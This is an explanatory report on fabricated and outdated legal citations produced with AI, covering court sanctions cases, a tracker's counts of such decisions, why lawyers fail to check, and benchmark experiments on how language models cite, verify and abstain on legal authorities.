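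English judges considered supervision in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A barrister's written case on behalf of a homeless man had cited five decisions that did not exist, and the local council asked the court to make his lawyers pay its wasted legal costs. BCLP's *Fake legal authorities AI hallucination or professional negligence* notes that the council also complained that the lawyers had misrepresented whether a statute required it to provide housing or only allowed it to. The statute was real, so this second complaint concerned a failed support check, meaning a check that a source backs the claim it is cited for.

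A judge ordered the lawyers to pay, and in June 2025 two senior judges reviewed their conduct. The barrister denied using AI to draft the document, but the judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI despite her denial. They decided against contempt proceedings but referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators. They also told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to adopt practical safeguards, and warned that future inquiries would examine whether those leaders had.

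A lawyer may also have to ask about an expert witness's use of AI. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, an expert on AI and misinformation, used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration for Minnesota's attorney general. The model apparently treated his notes to himself, such as "[cite]", as instructions to supply references, and the declaration cited academic articles that don't exist. According to Charlotin, the judge excluded the whole declaration, although Hancock stood by the substance of his opinions. The judge suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 might now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

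### When opponents and judges miss the error

Courts depend on each side to check the other's citations, and sometimes this works. Avianca's lawyers reported within two weeks that they could not find cases the other side had cited, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the inquiry in *Whiting*. In other lawsuits, the opponent did not notice the problem citations.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side legal fees, because that side had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court. Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota trial court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations to nonexistent cases. It said courts "should not be left as the last line of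 defense", but declined to sanction him because his own citations were real.

ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* lists a federal trial court in Mississippi and the Seventh Circuit among the courts that have faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. In it, Thomas Wilkinson of the American Bar Association's ethics committee calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Denying them fees seems easier to defend, because it gives them a financial reason to read what they are answering without making them pay for someone else's false statement.

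In a dispute over a pet dog, two fake cases ended up in a judge's order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos had sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of the dog. Munoz's lawyer cited the fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without questioning them, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial court adopted it.

Torres appealed, arguing that the trial court had wrongly relied on fake cases. The California appeals court agreed but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order. Two lawyers and a judge had read the citations at least four times between them without exposing the problem, and each repetition made the citations look more credible.

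Willison (2025), in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*, relays a report that another trial judge based an order on fake cases and an appeals court set it aside. In India, a tax tribunal withdrew its order in *Buckeye Trust* and heard the case again. The order had apparently repeated hallucinated authorities from one side's argument, and Charlotin also records reliance on repealed law.

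### Real but outdated authorities

*Lewis v. Eagle County Government* is unusual because the lawyer, Sara Green, failed all three checks, one after another. In July 2025 she sued a Colorado county for unpaid overtime on behalf of airport workers. The county had treated them as firefighters, who are exempt from the ordinary overtime rules. Green's first complaint relied on a federal regulation under which employees lost that exemption if they spent more than 20% of their time on other work. The regulation exists, but an amendment that took effect in 2011, fourteen years before she filed, had ended the 20% rule for firefighters.

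Green then amended the complaint, dropping the regulation but citing four cases that did not exist as cited, a real case that went against her argument, and another that had nothing to do with the statute. When the county's lawyers objected, she proposed a third version, which cited two real cases to show that courts routinely refuse to dismiss such claims early. She assured the court that the cases directly supported her, but neither had involved a request for early dismissal.

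Wang (2025), in *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, held that all three versions violated Rule 11 and counted the superseded regulation as part of the "repeated disregard for accurate legal authority". Green denied using AI and blamed disorganized notes. Wang thought the invented citations had the hallmarks of AI, but she didn't have to decide whether Green had used it, because Green admitted not checking her citations before filing the amended complaint. Wang ordered Green and her firm to pay $3,000 and awarded the county its legal fees. According to Charlotin, the court later set the fee award at $25,000.

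*Lewis* therefore shows that a judge can treat reliance on outdated law as a Rule 11 violation even when the source is real. It doesn't show what Wang would have done about the old regulation alone. Green dropped it after the county's lawyers raised the legal issues with her, and without the invented cases Wang might never have looked into it. The older practice was lenient. Castel cites a 1993 decision in which a judge in the same court admonished but did not sanction a lawyer who had failed to disclose that the only case supporting an argument had been vacated on appeal.

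In the Irish case *Coulston v Elliott* (2024), defendants without a lawyer argued that the court could not rely on section 19 of an 1881 property statute because a 2009 law had repealed it. The 2009 law did repeal the section, but another law reinstated it in 2013. The High Court rejected the argument as fallacious and imposed no penalty. The judge thought that generative AI or an unqualified adviser had probably produced the argument. A checker that stopped searching once it found the repeal would have made the same mistake.

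Both *Lewis* and *Coulston* involve legislation, not an overruled precedent, and neither court established that AI was responsible. Better examples are hard to find. Of 50 consecutive decisions that Charlotin lists from November 4 to 17, 2025, 39 involved fabricated material. He labels only two, *Lewis* and a Quebec case, as involving outdated law.

Outdated authorities may be that rare in AI-drafted filings, or the numbers could reflect how courts find errors. A judge who can't find a cited case has to ask where the citation came from, but a judge who finds that a case was overruled can simply apply the newer law. That mistake looks like ordinary poor research, so the judge may never mention AI in the ruling, and Charlotin includes only decisions that address AI use, whether established or alleged.

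Case reports also leave out invented citations that nobody noticed, those that lawyers quietly withdrew, and AI-drafted filings that were accurate, so they can't show how often AI-assisted lawyers get citations wrong or how many of those errors courts catch. If Torres had not appealed over the dog, probably nobody would have noticed the two fake cases in the trial court's file.

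## How often unchecked citations reach court, and why people do not check

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, was explaining the limits of language models to his students when he realized how little data there was on false citations in court. He started a list, which had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin doesn't think that is very many, all things considered. Judges, journalists and researchers now use his list as the standard measure of the problem.

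### What gets onto the list

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal, not a filing. The decision must discuss AI use more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed AI use, which he describes as a judgment call. Most entries concern citations, but in one Dutch tax appeal the court objected to a ChatGPT list of cars supposedly comparable to a Ferrari. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

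Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated advice. One filing can contain several kinds. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

Within the outdated category, Charlotin labels overturned case law and repealed law separately. Analyses of his downloadable data by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn and by Vaquill don't include a total for these labels. The run of 50 decisions from November 2025 discussed earlier included two entries with them. At that rate, the whole list would have about 93, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a dozen to about 300.

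There is some reason to think that courts miss outdated citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a test of language models on Indian law, found them confidently wrong about recent changes to statutes, so models do make this kind of mistake. Classifications of false citations also often have no category for it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) drew five categories from real court filings: nonexistent citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented content. The explanations that Lexis planned to add to its notices cover much the same errors. An overruled case that a lawyer quotes accurately, with the right page number, fits none of these categories. The low count is therefore poor evidence that outdated citations are rare.

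In early June 2026 it was possible to compare Charlotin's list with the opinions that the two big databases had flagged. UNC Law Library gives these figures for the United States:

| Source | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three counts are fairly close for federal courts. Most of the gap comes from state courts, where Charlotin had more than twice as many cases as Westlaw. He takes referrals from readers and also searches himself, so he may learn of state orders that the commercial databases never load. But all three counts depend on a judge having written about the problem, so their rough agreement doesn't mean they capture most false citations.

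### Who gets caught

People without lawyers account for most of the known cases. Vaquill counted the US entries on October 12, 2026, and found 885 involving pro se litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The share is higher in two other collections, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* for Britain and National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada’s fictitious case law crisis* for Canada.

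| Collection | Entries | No lawyer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Vaquill's count) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| UK (Lee) | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Canada (National Magazine) | 138 | 82% | Not stated |

Lee warns that his figures describe his collection and don't show which group makes more errors. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each submits and how many of those involve AI. The collections also differ in what they include. Lee accepts suspected and disputed cases, for example, and puts lawyers who represent themselves in the first group.

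For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 US cases from Charlotin's list, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were lawyers practicing alone and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyers who filed false citations represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

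Pfefferkorn also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so small firms may not be unusually careless. We would need their share of all court filings to tell whether they are overrepresented. Solo lawyers may have less time, no colleague to read a draft and, like the firm in *Mata*, no subscription to a good database. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing.

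Little is known about which software the lawyers used. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases identified a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. We can't conclude from these numbers that ChatGPT is less reliable than the other tools, because it may be the one most lawyers use.

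### Why the counts give no error rate

A false citation has to pass through several stages before anyone can count it:

> entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share noticed × share a court writes about × share the compiler finds

Only the number of entries on the list is known. Suppose courts received 100,000 AI-assisted filings in a year, 2% had a false citation, and a quarter of those ended up on the list. That would produce 500 entries. There would also be 500 entries if courts received 400,000 filings, 1% had a false citation, and an eighth of those ended up on the list.

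Each of these quantities has probably changed since 2023. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's list had grown from 149 cases in June to 690 in mid-December. It questioned whether this was just because people had become better at spotting fake citations, since nobody had found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That objection is weaker than it looks, because if a judge in 2023 didn't notice a fake case, there is no decision about it for Charlotin to find now, and few people go back to check the citations in a closed lawsuit.

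Opponents also have more reason to check citations than they once did. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opponents have learned they can ask to recover the cost of contesting a brief with fake citations. In one Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay the other side $59,500.

More recently the numbers have fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but late additions make recent quarters look smaller than they are. The list had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Demir reports that it had 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, so about 227 older decisions had been added since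 December. Sixty late additions to the third quarter would erase its fall from the second.

Other things could also lower the count. Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day last December and told Bloomberg Government that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". If he searched less, or if judges stopped writing about a problem that no longer seemed new, the list would grow more slowly even if filings were no better. The errors may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that false quotations and false statements of law are now a common form of the problem. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will pass a KeyCite search and perhaps a quick skim.

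For the same reasons, it is hard to say whether the problem is large. Jukka Ruohonen's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) suggests, correctly, that the 719 known cases then on the list were a very small share of American litigation. Ruohonen guesses that the total would still be relatively small if undetected cases were included, but nobody has measured how many there are.

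### Do sanctions deter?

People who argue that sanctions don't work usually point out that courts kept seeing fabricated citations after *Mata*. Liu and colleagues combined their own research with public datasets and found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. They quote judges who imposed heavier sanctions because lighter ones had not been enough. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

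This growth shows that sanctions have not stopped false citations, but they may still have reduced them, because far more people were using AI by then. If AI-assisted filings rose tenfold while fear of sanctions halved the share with false citations, the number of such filings would still rise fivefold. The recent fall doesn't show that sanctions work either, since better software or slower counting could also explain it.

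Sanctions may also be less of a threat than they seem from the headlines. Langham's (2026) figures for the United States, in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, show that courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases from 2025 (19%), but in only 58 of 668 cases from 2026 by late July (9%). Referrals to disciplinary authorities fell from 59 to 21. These figures don't clearly support her claim that judges have run out of patience. Part of the drop may disappear, though, because some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on sanctions.

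When lawyers have to pay, the amount is usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, including awards of fees. If a lawyer who never checked citations had a 1-in-50 chance of paying $3,000 for each brief, the expected cost would be $60 per brief, much less than the cost of the time needed to check it. The real chance is unknown, and a lawyer also risks public embarrassment, the loss of a client and professional discipline. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the lawyer entries. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

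A few lawyers have kept filing unchecked citations after being caught or trained. Charlotin records that in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case from December 2025, the court identified five other cases in which the same lawyer or firm had admitted misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case. One of them was faulted in four cases within 30 days, which may not have left him time to learn from the first. These counts leave out lawyers who changed their habits after a sanction, so they don't show how often sanctions fail.

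A pro se litigant who files one lawsuit in a lifetime is unlikely to have read about *Mata* or to know that a chatbot can invent a case. The threat of sanctions can't deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. Pfefferkorn notes that training courses and ethics opinions for lawyers won't reach pro se litigants either.

Better evidence would come from checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicized sanction. Researchers would also need a baseline from before chatbots, since Liu and colleagues found citation errors in older state supreme court briefs and mention a made-up citation that a court discussed in 2009. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's more modest proposal that federal courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would improve the count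 of sanctions but still miss errors that nobody noticed.

### How people explain not checking

Many of the first lawyers to face sanctions said they didn't know that AI could make things up, or thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, similarly said he had taken Google's Bard chatbot for a "super-charged search engine" when he used it to find three cases, all fake, to support his request for early release from court supervision. This excuse has become harder to believe as news of AI's made-up cases has spread, and Bloomberg Government reports that judges have therefore become more willing to impose large penalties.

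Other people assumed that somebody else had done the checking. Cohen gave the cases to his attorney, who put them in a filing, and the two had different ideas about who was supposed to verify them. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man appealing without a lawyer had hired a cheap online consultant to write his brief. At least 22 of its 24 case citations were fabricated, and the Missouri appeals court ordered him to pay $10,000. In the Australian case *In re Dayal*, the false citations came from an AI module in the lawyer's practice management software, and nobody at his firm checked them.

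Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, and health or family problems. She points out that all of these caused mistakes long before AI, and that overworked lawyers can now save time with AI but risk making a new kind of error.

These explanations come from people who were trying to avoid punishment, so they are weak evidence of what happened. A Spanish lawyer who cited 19 invented Constitutional Court decisions blamed a database error but offered no proof. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases of sanctioned lawyers and found that in many of them the judge thought admitting AI use would have been the simplest way to reduce the penalty. A lawyer who knows this has a reason to admit using AI, but also to exaggerate how little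 they knew about it.

Surveys include people who haven't been in trouble, although most of the recent ones don't cover practicing lawyers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across a fabricated citation reported checking AI output more often. Experience may have taught them to check, or students who check more may find more fakes. The survey relied on self-reports, and people tend to overstate good habits.

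*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the posters described checking the advice, by comparing answers from several models or, in some cases, by asking other Reddit users before acting. Some of the others may have checked without writing about it, so the study doesn't show what share didn't check. Comparing models is a weak check, because two models can make the same mistake.

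Lawyers who distrust AI can still fail to check its output. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. It also cites Schwarcz and Choi (2023), who found that language models help law students draft documents faster. Neither result shows how often a busy lawyer with a polished draft opens the cases it cites. Researchers could measure this by planting false citations in drafts, giving the drafts to practicing lawyers under realistic deadlines, and recording which citations they look up.

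### Is AI worth using if someone has to check everything?

In 2025 the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued that the more time lawyers save with AI, the more they need to check its output by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. He called this the "verification-value paradox".

Lawyers always had to read the cases they cite, so AI didn't create that work, but it has changed when the work happens. In traditional research, a lawyer finds a case, reads it and then decides to cite it, which means checking along the way that the case exists and supports the point. An AI draft already has its citations in place and looks finished, so reading the cases becomes a separate job at the end, when the lawyer most wants to file.

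Suppose a lawyer spends five hours searching and writing for a brief, and another five reading the 20 cases it cites, at 15 minutes each. If AI cuts the searching and writing to one hour, a lawyer who still reads every case finishes in six hours instead of ten, and one who skips the reading finishes in one. But if the AI draft cites 40 cases, reading them all brings the total to 11 hours, longer than the job takes without AI.

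The last possibility is plausible. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document, and that the cases they cited were more obscure than GPT-3.5's, which were mostly famous. Obscure cases are harder to check because fewer people know them. A lawyer can delete the unnecessary citations, and probably should. Liu and colleagues also cite Chang's (2026) argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more documents. In that case, the total amount of checking could grow even if each document had fewer errors.

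Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for work like a court brief, where every citation matters and a lawyer has to answer for it. It is weaker where a mistake does little harm. A lawyer who asks a model for possible counterarguments, or for leads to look up, can discard the bad ones without verifying everything. Someone who uses AI to tidy up their own paragraphs only needs to confirm that the citations haven't changed. The saving also depends on how much work checking takes, which could fall if automatic checkers become reliable.

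AI can save a lawyer time even when it increases the total amount of work, because the checking often falls to other people. If a lawyer spends one hour on a brief and doesn't read the cases it cites, the opponent, the law clerk and the judge may each have to look for cases that don't exist. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in one of the busiest federal courts in the country, complained in 2025 that she had few resources to spare for tracking down false AI citations.

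Checking is hardest for pro se litigants, who usually have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis and no training in how to read a case. CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, can help them find out whether a case exists, but it is harder to tell whether the case is still good law without a paid citator.

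## Experiments on how language models handle authorities

Experiments can show how often a model gets citations wrong, which counts of court filings cannot, because researchers ask questions with known answers and check every response. Most published tests used small models or models that their developers have since replaced, so the scores are better evidence of which checks are hard than of what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

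### Does the authority exist?

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, were the first to measure this on a large scale. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases. The fourteen kinds of question ranged from whether a case existed to what it had decided.

The researchers had an answer key for nine kinds of question. GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of these questions and Llama 2 to 88%. For the other five kinds, the researchers asked each question twice and counted contradictions, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. This gives only a minimum error rate, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

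Most of the questions behind the 58% asked for details of real cases, such as which judge wrote the opinion or whether the court had affirmed the decision below, so the figure is not a rate of invented cases. The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case and every case in the main test was real. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* existed, it was therefore likely to say yes whether or not the case was real.

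Liu and colleagues measured fabrication more directly. They collected court filings that contained AI errors, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if its name belonged to one case and its volume and page to another.

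About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although comparing a model with the best of its predecessors tends to make it look worse. These rates are minimums, because a real case counted as correct even if it was cited for something that wasn't in it.

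The newer models cited more obscure cases, but that doesn't explain the increase. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates. The prompts may have raised the error rates for all eight models. The published examples are requests for cases supporting a particular position, much like Schwartz's.

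The strongest models of late 2026 do far better, at least with statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Without a search tool, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small open models were still unreliable. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, for example, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

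Case citations are probably harder to get right than section numbers, because a guessed section number often matches a real section of a long code, while a guessed case name, volume and page almost never match a real decision. But a real section can still be the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. When answering from memory, nearly all the commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. They lost some points for citing additional sections that the court didn't mention, though these may still be relevant.

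Fabrication rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the database used to look up the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports an experiment that checked the same AI-written text against different versions of a national registry. The four systems appeared to hallucinate 15–21% of their citations when checked against one version, but only 0.1–1.1% when checked against a version built from the same source ten weeks later. The systems also ranked in a different order. Most of the apparent fabrications were probably real authorities missing from the earlier version.

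### Does it support the claim?

A model that has the whole opinion can usually tell whether a statement about it is true. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the text of recent decisions by New York's highest court. The models had to classify 3,396 short claims about the decisions, written like the notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The opinions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half, and contained no basis for the rest. Gemini 3 Flash preview classified 97% of the claims correctly, and every other model except Llama 3.3 70B reached about 90% or more. Gemini 3 Flash preview may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz had used it to extract the real notes that served as examples.

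Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that had no basis in the opinion. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the baseless claims. A model can catch a contradiction by finding one conflicting passage, but it has to check the whole document to establish that something is missing.

The hardest contradictions to detect were claims that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse. The models classified 86% of these correctly on average. Citing *Loper Bright* for a view found only in Justice Thomas's concurrence is a similar mistake.

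Some of the models' errors are debatable. One New York opinion upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offense. At least six of the seven models misclassified a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an injury accident, usually by accepting it. The claim is accurate, but Demir and Canbaz counted acceptance as an error because the opinion doesn't contain that description. Their strict standard helps catch models that fill gaps from memory, though many lawyers would also have accepted the claim.

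Page references are much harder to check. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs, altered some of them, and gave them with the cited text to fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the altered citation led to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic, even if it didn't support the statement.

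Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In the court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and flagged 4% of the valid citations. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page helped them find more errors but also led to more false alarms. Some of the altered references may have been acceptable, because courts often discuss a point over several pages. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

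### Can a model recognize an overruling?

To check validity, a lawyer or an AI agent has to find the later decision and then understand what it did to the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues tested only the second step. They collected 236 pairs, each consisting of a Supreme Court decision and the precedent or precedents it had expressly overruled. They then gave models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked three questions. The scores below are for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

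| Question | Correct answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | The names | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| Did it overrule this earlier case? | True | 75.4% | 42.4% |
| Did the earlier case overrule it? | False | 100% | 100% |

A model can answer the third question from the dates alone. The first question is harder because an opinion may cite dozens of cases, and a model got credit only if it named every one that the Court overruled. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for example, the Court overruled two precedents, but one model named only the more recent one.

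Gemini scored low on the second question mostly because it answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. It was wrong about only 5. GPT-5 answered "unknown" for 3 pairs and wrongly denied the overruling in 55. Those denials would do more harm, because a lawyer who believed them might go on citing an overruled precedent, while a lawyer who got an "unknown" would know to read the opinion.

The models did worse on older decisions. On the first question, GPT-5 scored 82% for decisions since 1954, 54% for those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% for earlier ones. Gemini's scores fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models learned mainly from modern legal writing. That may be true, but the earliest group has only 17 pairs, and Gemini's smaller decline shows that the older language is harder for some models than for others.

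The test also can't measure how often models report an overruling that never happened. The second question always involved a real overruling, so a model that answered "true" every time would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include later decisions that only distinguished or criticized the earlier case.

Without the text of the cases, the models of 2023 were very poor at identifying how cases affect each other. When Dahl and colleagues asked them whether one Supreme Court case agreed with another, they were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. The answer key came from Shepard's labels, which contain errors, but those errors alone probably can't explain such poor results.

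### How badly did the later case damage it?

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz tested whether models could recognize milder treatment too. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 how the later opinion had treated the earlier case in 239 citing relationships from Paul Hellyer's audit of citators. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad labels, classifying 79.1% of the relationships correctly. GPT-5-mini did best with the citators' more detailed labels, at 67.7%.

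These scores look less impressive given that a program that always chose the label "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, since that label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 9 of the 30 relationships in which the earlier case had lost its force, which are the most important to catch.

Shepard's failed on 33% of the negative relationships in Hellyer's audit, but it had to find the later opinions as well as label them. The models received the right opinion, or perhaps just the right paragraphs, which would make the task easier still. Demir and Canbaz describe the input both ways. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these models are better than Shepard's.

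Accuracy treats every wrong label alike, so Demir and Canbaz also scored how serious the mistakes were. They numbered the five broad labels by severity:

| Treatment of the earlier case | Severity |
|---|---|
| Invalidated | 5 |
| Criticized or questioned | 4 |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 |
| Conflict with other authorities noted | 2 |
| Neutral | 1 |

The error is the distance between the correct number and the model's answer. If a court has invalidated a case, calling it neutral is an error of 4 and calling it criticized is an error of 1. "Criticized" is still wrong, but it would at least prompt a lawyer to read the later opinion.

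This score can change which model looks best. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate with the detailed labels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower average severity error (0.38, compared with 0.43) because its mistakes, though more frequent, were less serious on average.

An average can still hide serious mistakes. With the broad labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.39, or about 94 points in total. It got 50 relationships wrong, so the average mistake was nearly two steps from the correct label. The scale also counts calling a harmless citation an invalidation as an error of 4, the same as missing a real invalidation. A false alarm might make a lawyer discard a good case or just spend a few minutes reading, while a missed invalidation might leave a brief without any legal basis.

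### The wrong version of a statute

Legislation creates a different validity problem, because a section can keep its number while its contents change. In one Thai case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because siblings weren't among the heirs named in the statute. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads today's text will cite the correct section but wrongly conclude that the sister was entitled to the money.

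Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models either the current text of the law or the version in force when the court decided the case. They graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric of the Thai bar examination. Models given the current text scored an average of 0.45 points lower where an amendment had changed the rule in question, but no lower where only the wording had changed. Where the legislature had repealed a cited section, scores fell by 0.79 points.

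A lawyer today faces the reverse problem of mistaking an old version of the law for the current one, as in the Colorado overtime case. The remedy is the same, which is to match the text to the relevant date. Few benchmarks would detect a model's failure to do this. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded whether a model had used the right version of the law.

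The experiment with outdated text did not include the strongest systems. They took the main test, in which a search tool returned only the law in force on the relevant date. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 out of 10 with the tool and 7.40 from memory. The best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39 with the tool. The scores with the tool show how well the models work with the right version of the law, but not whether they would notice the wrong one.

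### What happens when the right authority is missing

When a search finds no suitable authority, whether or not one exists, the best response is to abstain, meaning to report that nothing suitable turned up. Demir tested this in October 2026 using CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case but leaves out the description of its holding, and the model has to pick the missing description from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar-sounding one from another case.

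The six text-generating models often chose a holding anyway. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 38% of the 1,670 items, GLM 5.3 Flash in 62%, Mistral Small 2603 in 65%, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. Standard tests may encourage this, because guessing sometimes earns a point and abstaining usually earns none.

All six are relatively small or inexpensive models. Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning setting. He did not test Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra or the larger Gemini 4 models, so the results don't show how often those would choose a wrong holding.

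Asking a model how sure it is may not solve the problem. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave its wrong choices an average confidence of 91%. Ignoring answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but Demir notes that finding a suitable cutoff requires a set of questions with known answers.

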